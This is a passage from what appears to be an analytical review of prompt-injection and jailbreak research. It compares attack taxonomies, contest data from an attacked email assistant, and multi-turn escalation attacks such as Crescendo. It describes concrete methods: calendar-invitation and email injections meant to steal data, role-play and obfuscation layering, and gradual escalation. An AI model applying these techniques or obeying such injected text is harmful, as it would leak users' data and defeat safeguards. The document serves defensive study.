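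If injection only means entry, it comes before every jailbreak, because a model can't respond to text it hasn't received. This is true but of little use to a defender. Under Willison's definition or the PIAtlas one, the claim that injection comes first is more informative, but the grandmother example contradicts it.

### One text that does both

When an attack involves both prompt injection and jailbreaking, the two often come in the same text. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack on Google's assistant that enters through a calendar invitation. The invitation's title also gives the assistant a new role as an agent that opens links, and they count this role as the privilege escalation. The assistant receives the role and the instruction together when the user asks about upcoming events.

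They acknowledge that injection and jailbreaking often occur together but maintain that they are conceptually distinct. That is reasonable, but it doesn't put them in order, just as a burglary can be both "through a window" and "for jewellery" without either description coming first. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) both separate the two by the attacker's objective, and the latter adds that they often compound in practice.

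Experiments also suggest that a single technique can get past both trained refusals and models' resistance to commands in web pages. Ye and colleagues tested text that imitates a model's own reasoning, first in chat with 313 harmful requests. The six models, all from OpenAI, had complied with at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the imitation added, three of them complied more than 80% of the time, and the three versions of GPT-5 complied between 17% and 52% of the time. In the test with the web page and the secret file, the same kind of text raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

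Ye and colleagues explain both results by role confusion, in which a model judges who is speaking by how a text sounds rather than by the labels the software attaches. When they reworded the imitations to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also used a model's internal activity to estimate which speaker it attributed a text to. Over 1,000 attempts to steal data from agents, the success rate rose from 2% where this measure showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

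If this explanation is right, an attacker's text can get past a refusal by gaining authority, and there may be no separate second step. But the study covers only jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted speaker, and the grandmother story doesn't obviously do that.

A better argument for keeping the stages apart is that one text may have to pass two checks in a fixed order. A filter can inspect the text before the model reads it, and safety training affects what the model does afterwards. An attacker whose text fails at the filter never finds out how the model would have responded. But the order describes the defender's checks, and the attacker may still have to send only one message.

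Jailbreaking and prompt injection also require different checks. Willison warns that a company could buy a "prompt injection" detector that was trained on jailbreaks, and that it would stop the grandmother story but let through the email about the sales figures. The email contains nothing the detector was trained to recognise, because forwarding those figures is harmful only in that application.

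### Whether a jailbreak raises privileges

An intruder who escalates privileges on an ordinary computer gains new rights, such as an administrator's. The operating system enforces these rights, and they apply to whatever the intruder does next. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no equivalent of user accounts. They use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities it already has.

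The comparison is partly right, because a successful jailbreak makes more behaviour available to the attacker, but it gives the model no new permissions. An email assistant with no tool for deleting files still can't delete one after a jailbreak. The model's compliance is also less stable than an administrator's rights, because its output is partly random and the same text may work once and fail the next time. A company can't look up how likely its assistant currently is to comply, the way it can list its administrators.

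The term "privilege escalation" fits injection at least as well as jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several AI companies' documents as a ranking of the sources a model reads. The developer's hard safety rules are at the top, followed by the system prompt and then the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool results have no authority. An injection in a web page succeeds when the model obeys its text as if it came from a higher-ranked source, while a jailbreak targets the safety rules at the top.

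In both cases, text gets more influence than its source should have. But in the promptware model, no stage clearly covers the web page's gain in authority, and "escalation" refers to what happens after that gain.

### What the privilege-escalation column records

Readers can check how the boundary works in practice against the 36 attacks. Brodt and colleagues give each one a short label for how it escalated privileges, or leave the entry blank.

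| Label | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Control bypass | 12 |
| Instruction override | 10 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 2 |
| Instruction obfuscation | 2 |
| Automatic or delayed use of a tool | 2 |
| Automatic retrieval | 2 |
| Semantic bypass | 1 |
| Approval bypass | 1 |
| Tool confusion | 1 |
| Blank | 3 |

Only four of these are fairly clearly jailbreaks in the ordinary sense of overcoming safety training. They are ArtPrompt, the two attacks labelled as role-play jailbreaks, and the attack on Cursor in which an innocent-sounding code name hid a request for secret keys. The other case of obfuscation, which led GitHub's coding assistant to insert a backdoor into a program, may be a fifth.

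The two most common labels, which cover 22 attacks, are too broad to settle the matter. Brodt and colleagues don't define "control bypass", and they use it for attacks as different as taking over a user's account and stealing personnel records. "Instruction override" is close to Willison's and PIAtlas's definitions of injection. In their history of these attacks, Brodt and colleagues give the command to ignore previous instructions as an example of both early prompt injection and early jailbreaking.

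The remaining six labels mostly describe something other than a refusal. "Tool confusion" refers to Freysa, an AI agent that someone persuaded to send $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues attribute this to social engineering, such as pretending to be an administrator. Models have no general training against sending money, so the rule Freysa broke presumably came from its developers. "Approval bypass" concerns the software's requirement that a person confirm an action.

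The other four labels describe what the application did automatically or did later. In EchoLeak, the label refers to Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieving the attacker's email and mixing it with other material. This is how the text got into the context window, so it belongs to entry. Damianakis and Psounis add that the attacker worded the email as routine steps for its human recipient, which helped it past a classifier. But the promptware model also places evading input filters in initial access, which leaves little for the second stage.

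The calendar attack raises a similar problem. Brodt and colleagues label its privilege escalation "delayed tool invocation", because the assistant opens the link only after the user says something like "thank you". In their detailed analysis of the attack, however, they attribute the escalation to the assistant's new role. They also describe the delay as a way of evading defences during initial access, which is the previous stage.

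Some entries are hard to reconcile with each other. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's model Claude while it was operating a desktop computer. The attack was a request on a web page to download and run a program, and Willison called this about the simplest thing that could possibly work. Brodt and colleagues label the attack "instruction override".

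A year earlier, people had shown that text inside images could redirect GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's model that accepts pictures. In one case described by Willison, a user asked the model to describe an image containing the instruction to stop describing it and say hello, and the model said hello. That text explicitly replaced the user's instruction, yet the entry for these attacks is one of the three blanks.

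The column is easier to understand as a record of whatever helped an attack succeed after, or sometimes during, its entry. It can still help in studying individual attacks, but it doesn't show that 33 of them needed a jailbreak. Any count of stages per attack that includes this column is uncertain for the same reason.

The heading could also lead a defender to choose the wrong fix. Brodt and colleagues report that in GeminiJack, an attack on Google's assistant for businesses, the attacker only had to share a document or calendar invitation to trigger the theft of company data. They list "zero-click RAG" under privilege escalation. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means fetching documents to help a model answer. Training the assistant to refuse more kinds of harmful request would not stop it from fetching documents that strangers had shared.

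## Story framing and obfuscation: successive phases or layers of one message?

Even if injection and jailbreaking don't come in a reliable order, the techniques inside the attacker's text might. On one view, an attacker starts with a story framing that makes the model more cooperative, moves on to the technical injection, and then uses obfuscation to get past any remaining checks. This order would help a defender, because a story would be an early sign of injection and obfuscation.

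Researchers can test part of this view without watching an attack unfold. If attackers regularly move from story framing to obfuscation, the two should often appear in the same attacks. The best evidence comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who used PIAtlas to classify thousands of attack texts by how they were constructed.

### Six things an attacker can change

Damianakis and Psounis use a running example in which an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They keep that request fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to get the assistant to comply. Their six answers are the six classes of PIAtlas.

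| Class | What the attacker changes | In the meeting-notes example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The email cancels earlier instructions, or presents sending the notes as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Formatting imitates a message from the user |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | The request is in code, in another language or in euphemisms |
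| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The sender claims to be the user's manager |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The assistant is supposedly a character in a play |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | The email forbids the assistant to refuse |

The classes apply to pieces of a text, so one attack can have several. Each piece normally gets one class, but obfuscation can share a piece with any other class because it rewrites words that already have another function. For example, a story translated into a rare language is still a story. Obfuscation may therefore not occupy a separate piece of the text, which makes it an odd candidate for a separate phase.

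Two of the classes, scenario framing and social engineering, cover what people loosely call telling the model a story. Scenario framing sets up a fictional world or gives the model a persona, while social engineering makes false claims about the real world, including the sender's identity. This is close to the distinction between a narrative wrapper and a pretext, except that social engineering also includes urgency, emotional appeals and arguments that the model has a duty to help.

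Damianakis and Psounis regard their count of six classes as provisional. They compared the classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh, although nearly half of those categories described something other than how an attack is constructed, such as the attacker's goal.

### What the benchmark attacks contain

They labelled 8,663 templates, attack texts with a placeholder for the specific request. Of these, 4,663 are "curated" templates from 13 benchmarks, which are published test sets for evaluating defences. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. One of the two authors then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes. Because there was only one human annotator, it isn't known how closely a second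 person would have agreed on where one class ends and another begins.

About 77% of curated attacks use only one or two classes, and none uses more than five. Obfuscation appears in 252 templates, but only four of them use it alone.

That last figure mostly follows from the labelling rules, so it isn't strong evidence that attackers layer their techniques. Any text that gives a command counts as instruction manipulation, which therefore appears in 99% of curated templates. An encoded command already belongs to two classes, even if it contains no story, false authority or other persuasion. So the figure shows that, as one would expect, people rarely obfuscate text that contains no instruction.

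The curated data give little support to the idea that stories lead to obfuscation. Only 5% of the curated templates contain any obfuscation, so at most 5% can combine it with a story. Templates combine scenario framing with social engineering much more often. Of the roughly 630 curated templates that use scenario framing, 482 also give the model a real-world reason to comply.

### People attacking a defended assistant

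Benchmark templates are a poor guide to what attackers do when something blocks them, because researchers often write the templates in bulk from a few patterns. The other 4,000 labelled templates come from a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant.

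Each participant wrote an email. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about a topic. An attempt succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant sent the right message to an address chosen by the organisers. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they knew how the defences worked, learned which of these conditions each attempt had met, and could try again without penalty.

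The labels from the contest look very different from those for the benchmarks.

| | Curated benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |
| Only one or two classes | 77% | 23% |

The class shares add up to an average of 1.9 classes per curated template and 3.3 per contest template. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence rely far more on faking the source of a text and hiding its content.

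This conclusion is solid for obfuscation, but two of the other contrasts depend heavily on which benchmarks are in the curated set. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and practically none of them contain social engineering, obfuscation or scenario framing. Without ASB, social engineering's share of the curated set rises from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the contest's 67%.

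The drop in scenario framing may not be real. About 550 of the roughly 630 curated templates with scenario framing come from BrowseSafe, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. Without BrowseSafe, the curated share falls from 14% to about 2%, which is lower than in the contest. Without either benchmark, it is about 5%, nearly the same as in the contest. The curated share of obfuscation is at most about 13% with any of these exclusions, still far below 69%.

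The label "obfuscation" is broad, however, covering rewording, added noise, and requests written as data or code, as well as ciphers and altered letters. Contest participants had to get the assistant to call a tool with the right recipient and content, and some may have written the request as structured data just to be precise. PIAtlas would count this as obfuscation even if they weren't trying to hide anything.

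The contest sample also comes only from the first of two phases, and it over-represents attempts that got the assistant to use its email tool. Only 1.4% of the distinct contest submissions in the wider collection reached their goal, so the labels mainly describe what people tried.

### How often a story and obfuscation can occur together

The shares for single classes limit how often two classes can occur together, but they don't give the actual overlap. Scenario framing appears in 4% of the contest templates, so if "story" means an invented world or persona, at most 4% of these attacks can have gone from a story to obfuscation.

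Social engineering, by contrast, must overlap with obfuscation in at least 35.3% of the contest templates. Obfuscation appears in 68.7% of them and social engineering in 66.6%, so even if all 31.3% without obfuscation used social engineering, the other 35.3% would have to use both.

Any errors in the labels carry over to these limits. When Damianakis and Psounis used the human labels to correct the shares, obfuscation fell to 63.2% and social engineering to 59.3%, while scenario framing rose to 5.3%. The minimum overlap between obfuscation and social engineering is then 22.5%, or about 12% if both shares are at the bottom of their 95% intervals. The maximum overlap between scenario framing and obfuscation is about 8%, with scenario framing at the top of its interval. The overlap between obfuscation and social engineering is still larger, but by a much smaller margin than the uncorrected figures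 suggest.

The answer depends largely on whether a pretext counts as a story. One successful contest entry was a chatty email from a supposed colleague who claimed to be in trouble with the boss, asked for a small errand and promised pizza and beer in return. Most people would call that a story, but PIAtlas classes it as social engineering because the claims are about the real world and the assistant isn't asked to imagine anything.

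*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, puts academic pretexts and fictional narratives in one category, "intent concealment", and obfuscation in a separate category at the same level. A single attack can belong to both. A defender using this scheme would probably find far more attacks that combine a story with obfuscation than one using PIAtlas would find in the same set of emails.

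A wider definition supports the view that stories come first, but by less than the 35% minimum overlap suggests. That figure covers all social engineering, including bare urgency and appeals to duty, so the minimum for pretexts alone is lower and could be zero. A large overlap also doesn't mean that attackers deliberately pair obfuscation with social engineering. Each is so common that about 46% of the templates would have contained both even if participants had chosen them independently.

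Contestants also had little reason to invent a fictional world because, as in Willison's sales-figures example, the assistant had no trained refusal for a story to overcome. Fiction might even have made the attack less likely to work, since a model that treated the request as part of a story could describe sending an email without sending one.

Stories are more common in jailbreaks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) labeled conversations in which people tried to get around a model's safeguards, and most conversations received several labels. Role play was the most common technique in these combined attacks. It appeared 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the model was told to act as an imaginary AI. The 4% limit for emails sent to an assistant therefore shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

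### Why attackers combine techniques

An attacker may combine techniques because different checks examine different things. LLMail-Inject used several kinds of defence:

- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, looks for injections in the wording of the email.
- TaskTracker examines a model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, to detect whether it has drifted from the user's task.
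- A second language model judges whether the email is an attack.
- Spotlighting marks the email as outside material and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in it.

On some levels, a participant had to get past all of these defenses at once. Altered spelling might get an email past a classifier that checks wording, but it does nothing to make the assistant follow the email's instructions.

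These aims can also conflict. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that about 29,000 distinct entries triggered the email tool, but only about 3,000 of these also escaped detection. Entries that the defences caught were substantially more likely to trigger the tool than those they missed. Presumably, wording direct enough to make the assistant use the tool is also easier to recognise as an attack, so participants had to balance the two aims.

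The top teams often mixed several techniques in one email. They imitated the formatting of a conversation, switched languages, altered characters, and added invented exchanges about the email. Some put the injection in the subject line and kept the body looking normal. How much of this they needed also depended on the assistant's model. Phi-3, a model from Microsoft, followed direct instructions, but the teams had to mislead OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini into treating the request as part of the user's task.

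Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, separate the checks more systematically into four checkpoints. Each one checks either the user's input or the model's output, for either suspicious words or harmful intent. They changed 81 harmful requests with 13 techniques aimed at particular checkpoints and sent the results to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored every reply, from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for full compliance, with two levels in between.

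Plain requests scored an average of 7% on both GPT-5 and Claude, and 21% on Gemini. Requests that swapped letters for similar symbols, or were split into pieces, scored slightly lower than plain requests on all three models. Some of Claude's replies described the trick before the refusal. Putting the request in a research, defensive, investigative or fictional context raised the average scores to 62% on GPT-5, 45% on Claude and 72% on Gemini.

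Most of that gain came from partial answers. GPT-5 fully complied with only 7% of the framed requests, Claude with 3% and Gemini with 33%. The scores also depend on how Claude judged borderline replies, such as general information about recognising a crime. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 replies, but some of the replies it scored were its own.

Differences in definition partly explain the apparent conflict between these results and the contest, where obfuscation was widespread. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also tested euphemisms, which PIAtlas would count as obfuscation, and these did better than plain requests on all three models. The defences also differed. Contest participants knew that separate detectors would check their emails, while disguising a request sent straight to a chat model may only make it more conspicuous. Hong and colleagues also caution that a transformed request may fail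 because the model couldn't carry it out, which would look like good safety training in the results.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found even higher scores for techniques aimed at the output checks, and concluded that these checks are the weakest. But the prompts used to test those techniques also included a legitimate-sounding context, so the results can't separate weak output checks from the effect of the framing. They left deliberate combinations of techniques for future work. They also described the four-checkpoint pipeline as an abstraction, since safety training affects a model's behaviour throughout. As with filters and refusals, any sequence here is a sequence of defences.

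ReNeLLM, a 2024 method for generating jailbreaks, provides evidence that combinations can matter. It combines two techniques, rewording a request and nesting it in a scenario, which roughly correspond to obfuscation and story framing. According to McHugh, neither technique alone was enough on every model its developers tested. Nesting alone worked well against GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, but the chat versions of Llama-2 resisted it better, so rewording was needed only against some models.

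More layers don't necessarily make an attack stronger, however. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from a pool of 67 techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. On Grok 4.5, random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts, while combinations guided by experts produced 385 in 500. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations produced 18 in 1,000 and guided ones 231 in 500. The experts used a small set of effective techniques, whereas the random combinations included some that made an attack less likely to work. Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

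### One email, part by part

McHugh's component model helps show how such techniques fit together. It includes two easily confused components, the carrier and concealment. The carrier is innocent-looking material that would pass as ordinary work even without the attack. Concealment transforms or hides text so that a person or filter is less likely to notice it. In the example of the CV with a line of text in the background colour, the CV is the carrier and the colour is the concealment.

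The invented email below has the same aim as the earlier example, getting an assistant to send meeting notes to an outsider.

| Part of the email | Function | PIAtlas class | McHugh's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line and news about a real project | Gets the email retrieved and makes it look normal | None | Carrier |
| Formatting that imitates a new message from the user | Makes the rest seem to come from someone the assistant obeys | Structural spoofing | Context-break |
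| Claim that an auditor is waiting for the notes | Gives a reason to comply | Social engineering | Privilege escalation, in the sense of misusing existing permissions |
| Request for the notes, in another language | States the aim and avoids a filter that reads only English | Instruction manipulation and obfuscation | Payload and concealment |
| Outside address | Gets the notes to the attacker | None | Return channel |

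The assistant encounters the email's pretext and obfuscation together, not as successive events. The request is already obfuscated when the email arrives, and the auditor's supposed deadline has no effect until the assistant reads the email as a whole.

If the attacker replaced the auditor with a play in which the assistant is a courier, the PIAtlas class would change to scenario framing. McHugh's component would be a carrier if the play served as cover for the request, or privilege escalation, in the sense of a jailbreak, if the play gave the assistant a role in which it no longer refuses.

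McHugh matches the components to the seven promptware stages. Carriers and concealment usually belong to initial access, while a persona that overcomes a refusal belongs to privilege escalation. So in an attack that uses both disguised text and a persona, the obfuscation would belong to an earlier stage than the story, which is the reverse of the order under test. A single component can also have a role in many stages, as the payload does in five of the seven, from reconnaissance to the final goal.

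The context-break, by which the attacker's text gains its authority, doesn't appear in McHugh's table of stages at all.

McHugh also reports a combined attack that succeeded in an authorised test of several cooperating agents. One message contained an ordinary-looking handoff from one agent to another, a claim that the session was an approved diagnostic, and a request for customer data with a classic SQL injection in it. A detector that checks only the chat text or only for SQL injection would miss half of this attack.

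### Order in a text, in time and in history

The labels in PIAtlas are an unordered set, so two emails with identical labels may present the pretext and the encoded request in opposite orders. The released data could show which usually comes first, because nearly every label has an exact quotation from the text. But that order wouldn't establish a sequence of phases, because the model processes the entire message before it begins to reply, and the attacker can't see whether the story worked before adding the obfuscation.

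One kind of dependence does exist within a single message. If an attacker encodes an entire story, the model has to make sense of the code before the story can influence it. Human and automated annotators using PIAtlas likewise decode any hidden text before they apply the other tests. In both cases, the reader deals with the obfuscation before the story, even though the attacker presumably wrote the story first.

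Attackers may also change technique from one attempt to the next. LLMail-Inject's records include timestamps and team identifiers, so an analyst could check whether teams began with simple pretexts and added obfuscation after the defences caught them. That would show how people search for a working attack. The email that succeeds would still be a single message, and a defender who saw only that email would get no warning from the failed attempts.

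The idea that stories come first fits the field's history somewhat better. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found some form of pretending in 97.44% of the jailbreak prompts they collected, and 77.6% used pretending alone. Three years later, ciphers had become prominent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguise both the input and the output with a cipher.

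Even this history isn't a clear progression. The 2023 collection consists of prompts for a chatbot, while the 2026 set was chosen to cover realistic techniques against stronger safeguards, so the change may reflect the different targets more than the passage of time. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions were already in use in 2022, before the ChatGPT prompts that Liu and colleagues studied. One of their 2023 prompts already combined an invented scenario with translation between languages. A technique that became popular later can be added to an attack at any point, or appear in the same sentence as an older one.

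Timm and colleagues sort their 67 techniques by function, which makes the difference between layers and phases especially clear. Twenty-three core strategies carry the harmful request, for example in a document with a gap for the model to fill in. Another 21 augmentations support the request, for example with a persona or false authority, and 17 transformations change its form, for example by encoding it. An attacker can combine these techniques in a single input. The augmentations alone allow about two million possible selections, since each of the 21 can be present or absent.

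Only the remaining six techniques, the follow-ups, have to come later. These are prepared messages that the attacker sends after the model has replied, for instance to ask for more detail. By then the model's first answer is in the context window, so one step can prepare for another.

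## Conversations that escalate: when the phases are separate turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages, and the model answers each one before the next arrives. The steps therefore happen in sequence, whereas those in a single email all reach the model together. The best-known example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a harmless question related to the real aim, then asks for slightly more in each message, usually by referring to something in the model's last answer. With a model trained never to swear, a user might start with the history of sailors' slang and move gradually toward swearing, without ever asking for it outright.

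Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks by hand on seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although a separate filter on Google's Gemini service blocked the output in two of these. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the conversation. A finished Crescendo transcript can therefore look like a steady escalation even if the attacker found the steps by trial and error.

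### Why small steps can work

Safety training and filters work best when a single message makes the harmful intent explicit, but a Crescendo attack doesn't need such a message. The model's answers stay in the context window, so the attacker can refer to them instead of stating the request. Russinovich and colleagues add that models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they produced themselves. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

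Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the effect inside a model. They used Llama-3-8B with and without "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Earlier tests had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, as scored by a model. The scorer wasn't always reliable, so the researchers built five successful attacks by hand to study closely.

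They trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether it was processing a harmful or a harmless answer. They then kept each conversation's final harmful answer fixed and varied how many preceding turns the model saw. With more turns, the classifier generally judged less of the same answer to be harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

Pasting the whole conversation into one user message hardly changed the classifier's results, and the attack generally still worked. So the model doesn't have to go through the exchange step by step, as long as the text is in its context window. The attacker normally needs the separate turns because the model writes half of that text.

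An attacker can also invent the earlier exchange. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes an automated search for simulated conversations, developed against an open model and then tried unchanged on others. Of 40 attempts per model, 70% on GPT-5 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 produced answers that scored at least 4 out of 5.

It is uncertain how much extra turns help an attack. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single messages grows with the number of turns. But it groups requests by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, so the groups with more turns probably contain requests that are harder to jailbreak with a single message. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), where one agent learns to manipulate another, attacks limited to a single message reached a peak success rate of 73.1% in training, compared with 77.4% for attacks allowed up to three turns.

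### Crescendo against newer models

Published success rates for Crescendo differ so much that they are hard to use without knowing how the testers counted successes. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. It allowed each attack at most ten exchanges with the model and counted a success only when three automated judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5. *ICON* (2026), which uses Crescendo as a baseline for a new attack, reports Crescendo success rates of 85.0% on GPT-5.1 and 92.5% on Claude 4.5.

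It seems unlikely that GPT-5.1 was so much weaker than GPT-5. Differences in judging and in the number of tries could explain much of the gap. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a different attack based on the foot-in-the-door effect succeeded on 86.8% of requests with GPT-4o according to the attack's own judge, but all three judges agreed that it succeeded on only 17.6%.

The most recent Claude models resist most automated attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests, and the most successful of four families of attack worked on 5.0% to 8.8% of them, depending on the model. That family searches through many versions of a prompt, so the figures are weak evidence about gradual escalation.

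Successful attacks may also not need a long escalation. *ADVERSA* (2026) covers 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. Four ended in a jailbreak, and in three of these the model complied with the first message. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied in the second round after the attacker recast the request as a security awareness simulation. None of the four successes looks much like Crescendo, though fifteen conversations are too few for a general conclusion.

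### Distinct phases or a steady drift

An attacker can escalate a conversation by changing tactics, for example by setting up a story, then asking for details, then applying pressure. The attacker can also make the same kind of move every time, with each request a little closer to the goal. A defender who expects changes of tactic can treat one tactic as a warning of the next, while a defender who expects steady drift would measure how far the conversation has moved.

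*Deceptive Delight*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes an attack that changes the task between turns. The first message asks for a story connecting one harmful topic with harmless ones. The second asks the model to expand on each topic, and an optional third asks for more about the harmful one. In 8,000 tests on eight unnamed models with content filters switched off, the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for sending the harmful topics directly. Harmfulness scores rose by 21% from the second turn to the third. A fourth turn brought no significant increase, and on some models the scores fell slightly.

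Here, unlike in the single-email case, a story comes first and prepares for what follows, but what follows is a request for detail, with no separate obfuscation step. Unit 42 chose this order in advance, so its tests don't measure how often attackers choose it themselves. *Automating Deception* (2025) has the same problem, because GPT-5 wrote its 1,500 scenarios from a five-step template. A check found a coherent escalating structure in 96.2% of them, as one would expect from the template.

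A better test would use conversations that people wrote freely and label the tactic in each turn. Suppose 100 conversations contain both a story and an encoded request. Attackers are following an order if the story comes first in 90 of them, but not if it comes first in about 50. If conversations drifted steadily instead of moving through phases, the same label would mostly repeat while the requests became more harmful.

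### What attackers do from turn to turn

The red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* produced conversations that roughly fit this pattern. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They had nine tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word or produce harmful information. The dataset has 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%). Giarrusso and colleagues sorted the tactics into seven overlapping families.

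| Family | Typical tactic | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Giving the model a role or a story | 696 (51%) | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Telling the model to ignore its rules or not to refuse | 624 (46%) | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Burying the request in a complicated task | 289 (21%) | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Appealing to authority, emotion or urgency | 250 (18%) | 14.4% |
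| Data poisoning | Adding false or gradually worsening material to the conversation | 198 (15%) | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changing the spelling, wording or language | 139 (10%) | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claiming that the model is in an administrator mode | 100 (7%) | 11.0% |

Gradual escalation, called "incremental poisoning", belongs to the data poisoning family. Students used it as their only tactic in 36 conversations and succeeded in 12. That success rate is much higher than average, but the sample is small and the tasks varied in difficulty.

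Only about 10% of the conversations contain obfuscation, so at most about 10% can have moved from a story to obfuscation. The labels don't show how many did, because they apply to whole conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues leave the analysis of changes over time to future work, but the dataset is public, so other researchers could relabel it turn by turn. The conversations contain about three attacker messages on average, which leaves little room for a long series of phases.

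A second collection, MHJ, contains 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), they use seven tactics, including obfuscation, injection and direct requests.

Some newer work does label individual turns, although for attacks that a model wrote. In one example from *CoFiBreak* (2026), the attacker says in the first turn that it is writing a story. The second turn gets no label, the third uses a logical argument, and the fourth and fifth escalate gradually, with the fifth also asking for a particular format. The method then reduces these labels to proportions (40% gradual escalation and 20% for each of the other three), which don't record the order of the tactics, because its purpose is to train an attacker that varies them.

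Wrong labels can also create the appearance of phases. In *PsychJail* (2026), judges checked whether each message used the persuasion tactic that the attacking model had declared. Before further training, opening messages often contained only general small talk under a label such as "storytelling". The training raised the share of opening messages that matched their label by 31.3 percentage points and changed later turns much less. Counting the declared tactics in conversations from before the training could therefore have shown an opening story phase that was largely absent from the text.

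Counts of transitions need similar care. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) includes a table of how often an automated system follows one attack with another. The system often started with prompts that contain worked examples and rarely chose the same attack twice in a row. The table describes successive attacks on the same test case, so it is closer to a record of trial and error than to the course of a conversation. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) comes closer to what is needed because it estimates how likely each type of reply is after each type of scam tactic. Researchers could use the same calculation to find which tactic an attacker tends to use next.

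### Shuffling the turns

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and tested whether the arrangement of the turns matters. They compared the foot-in-the-door attack, which escalates gradually, with repeating a refused request in slightly different words. On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and gradual escalation 71%. The other three models showed the same pattern. The exact rates are doubtful because the judges disagreed so much about this attack in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but the large gap between repetition and escalation suggests that the content of the earlier turns matters as well as their number.

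The second experiment comes close to shuffling the turns of a conversation. The attacker asks a series of preparatory questions, each graded for harmfulness, and then makes the harmful request. The questions either become steadily more harmful, stay mild throughout, or come in a mixed order.

| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
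| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

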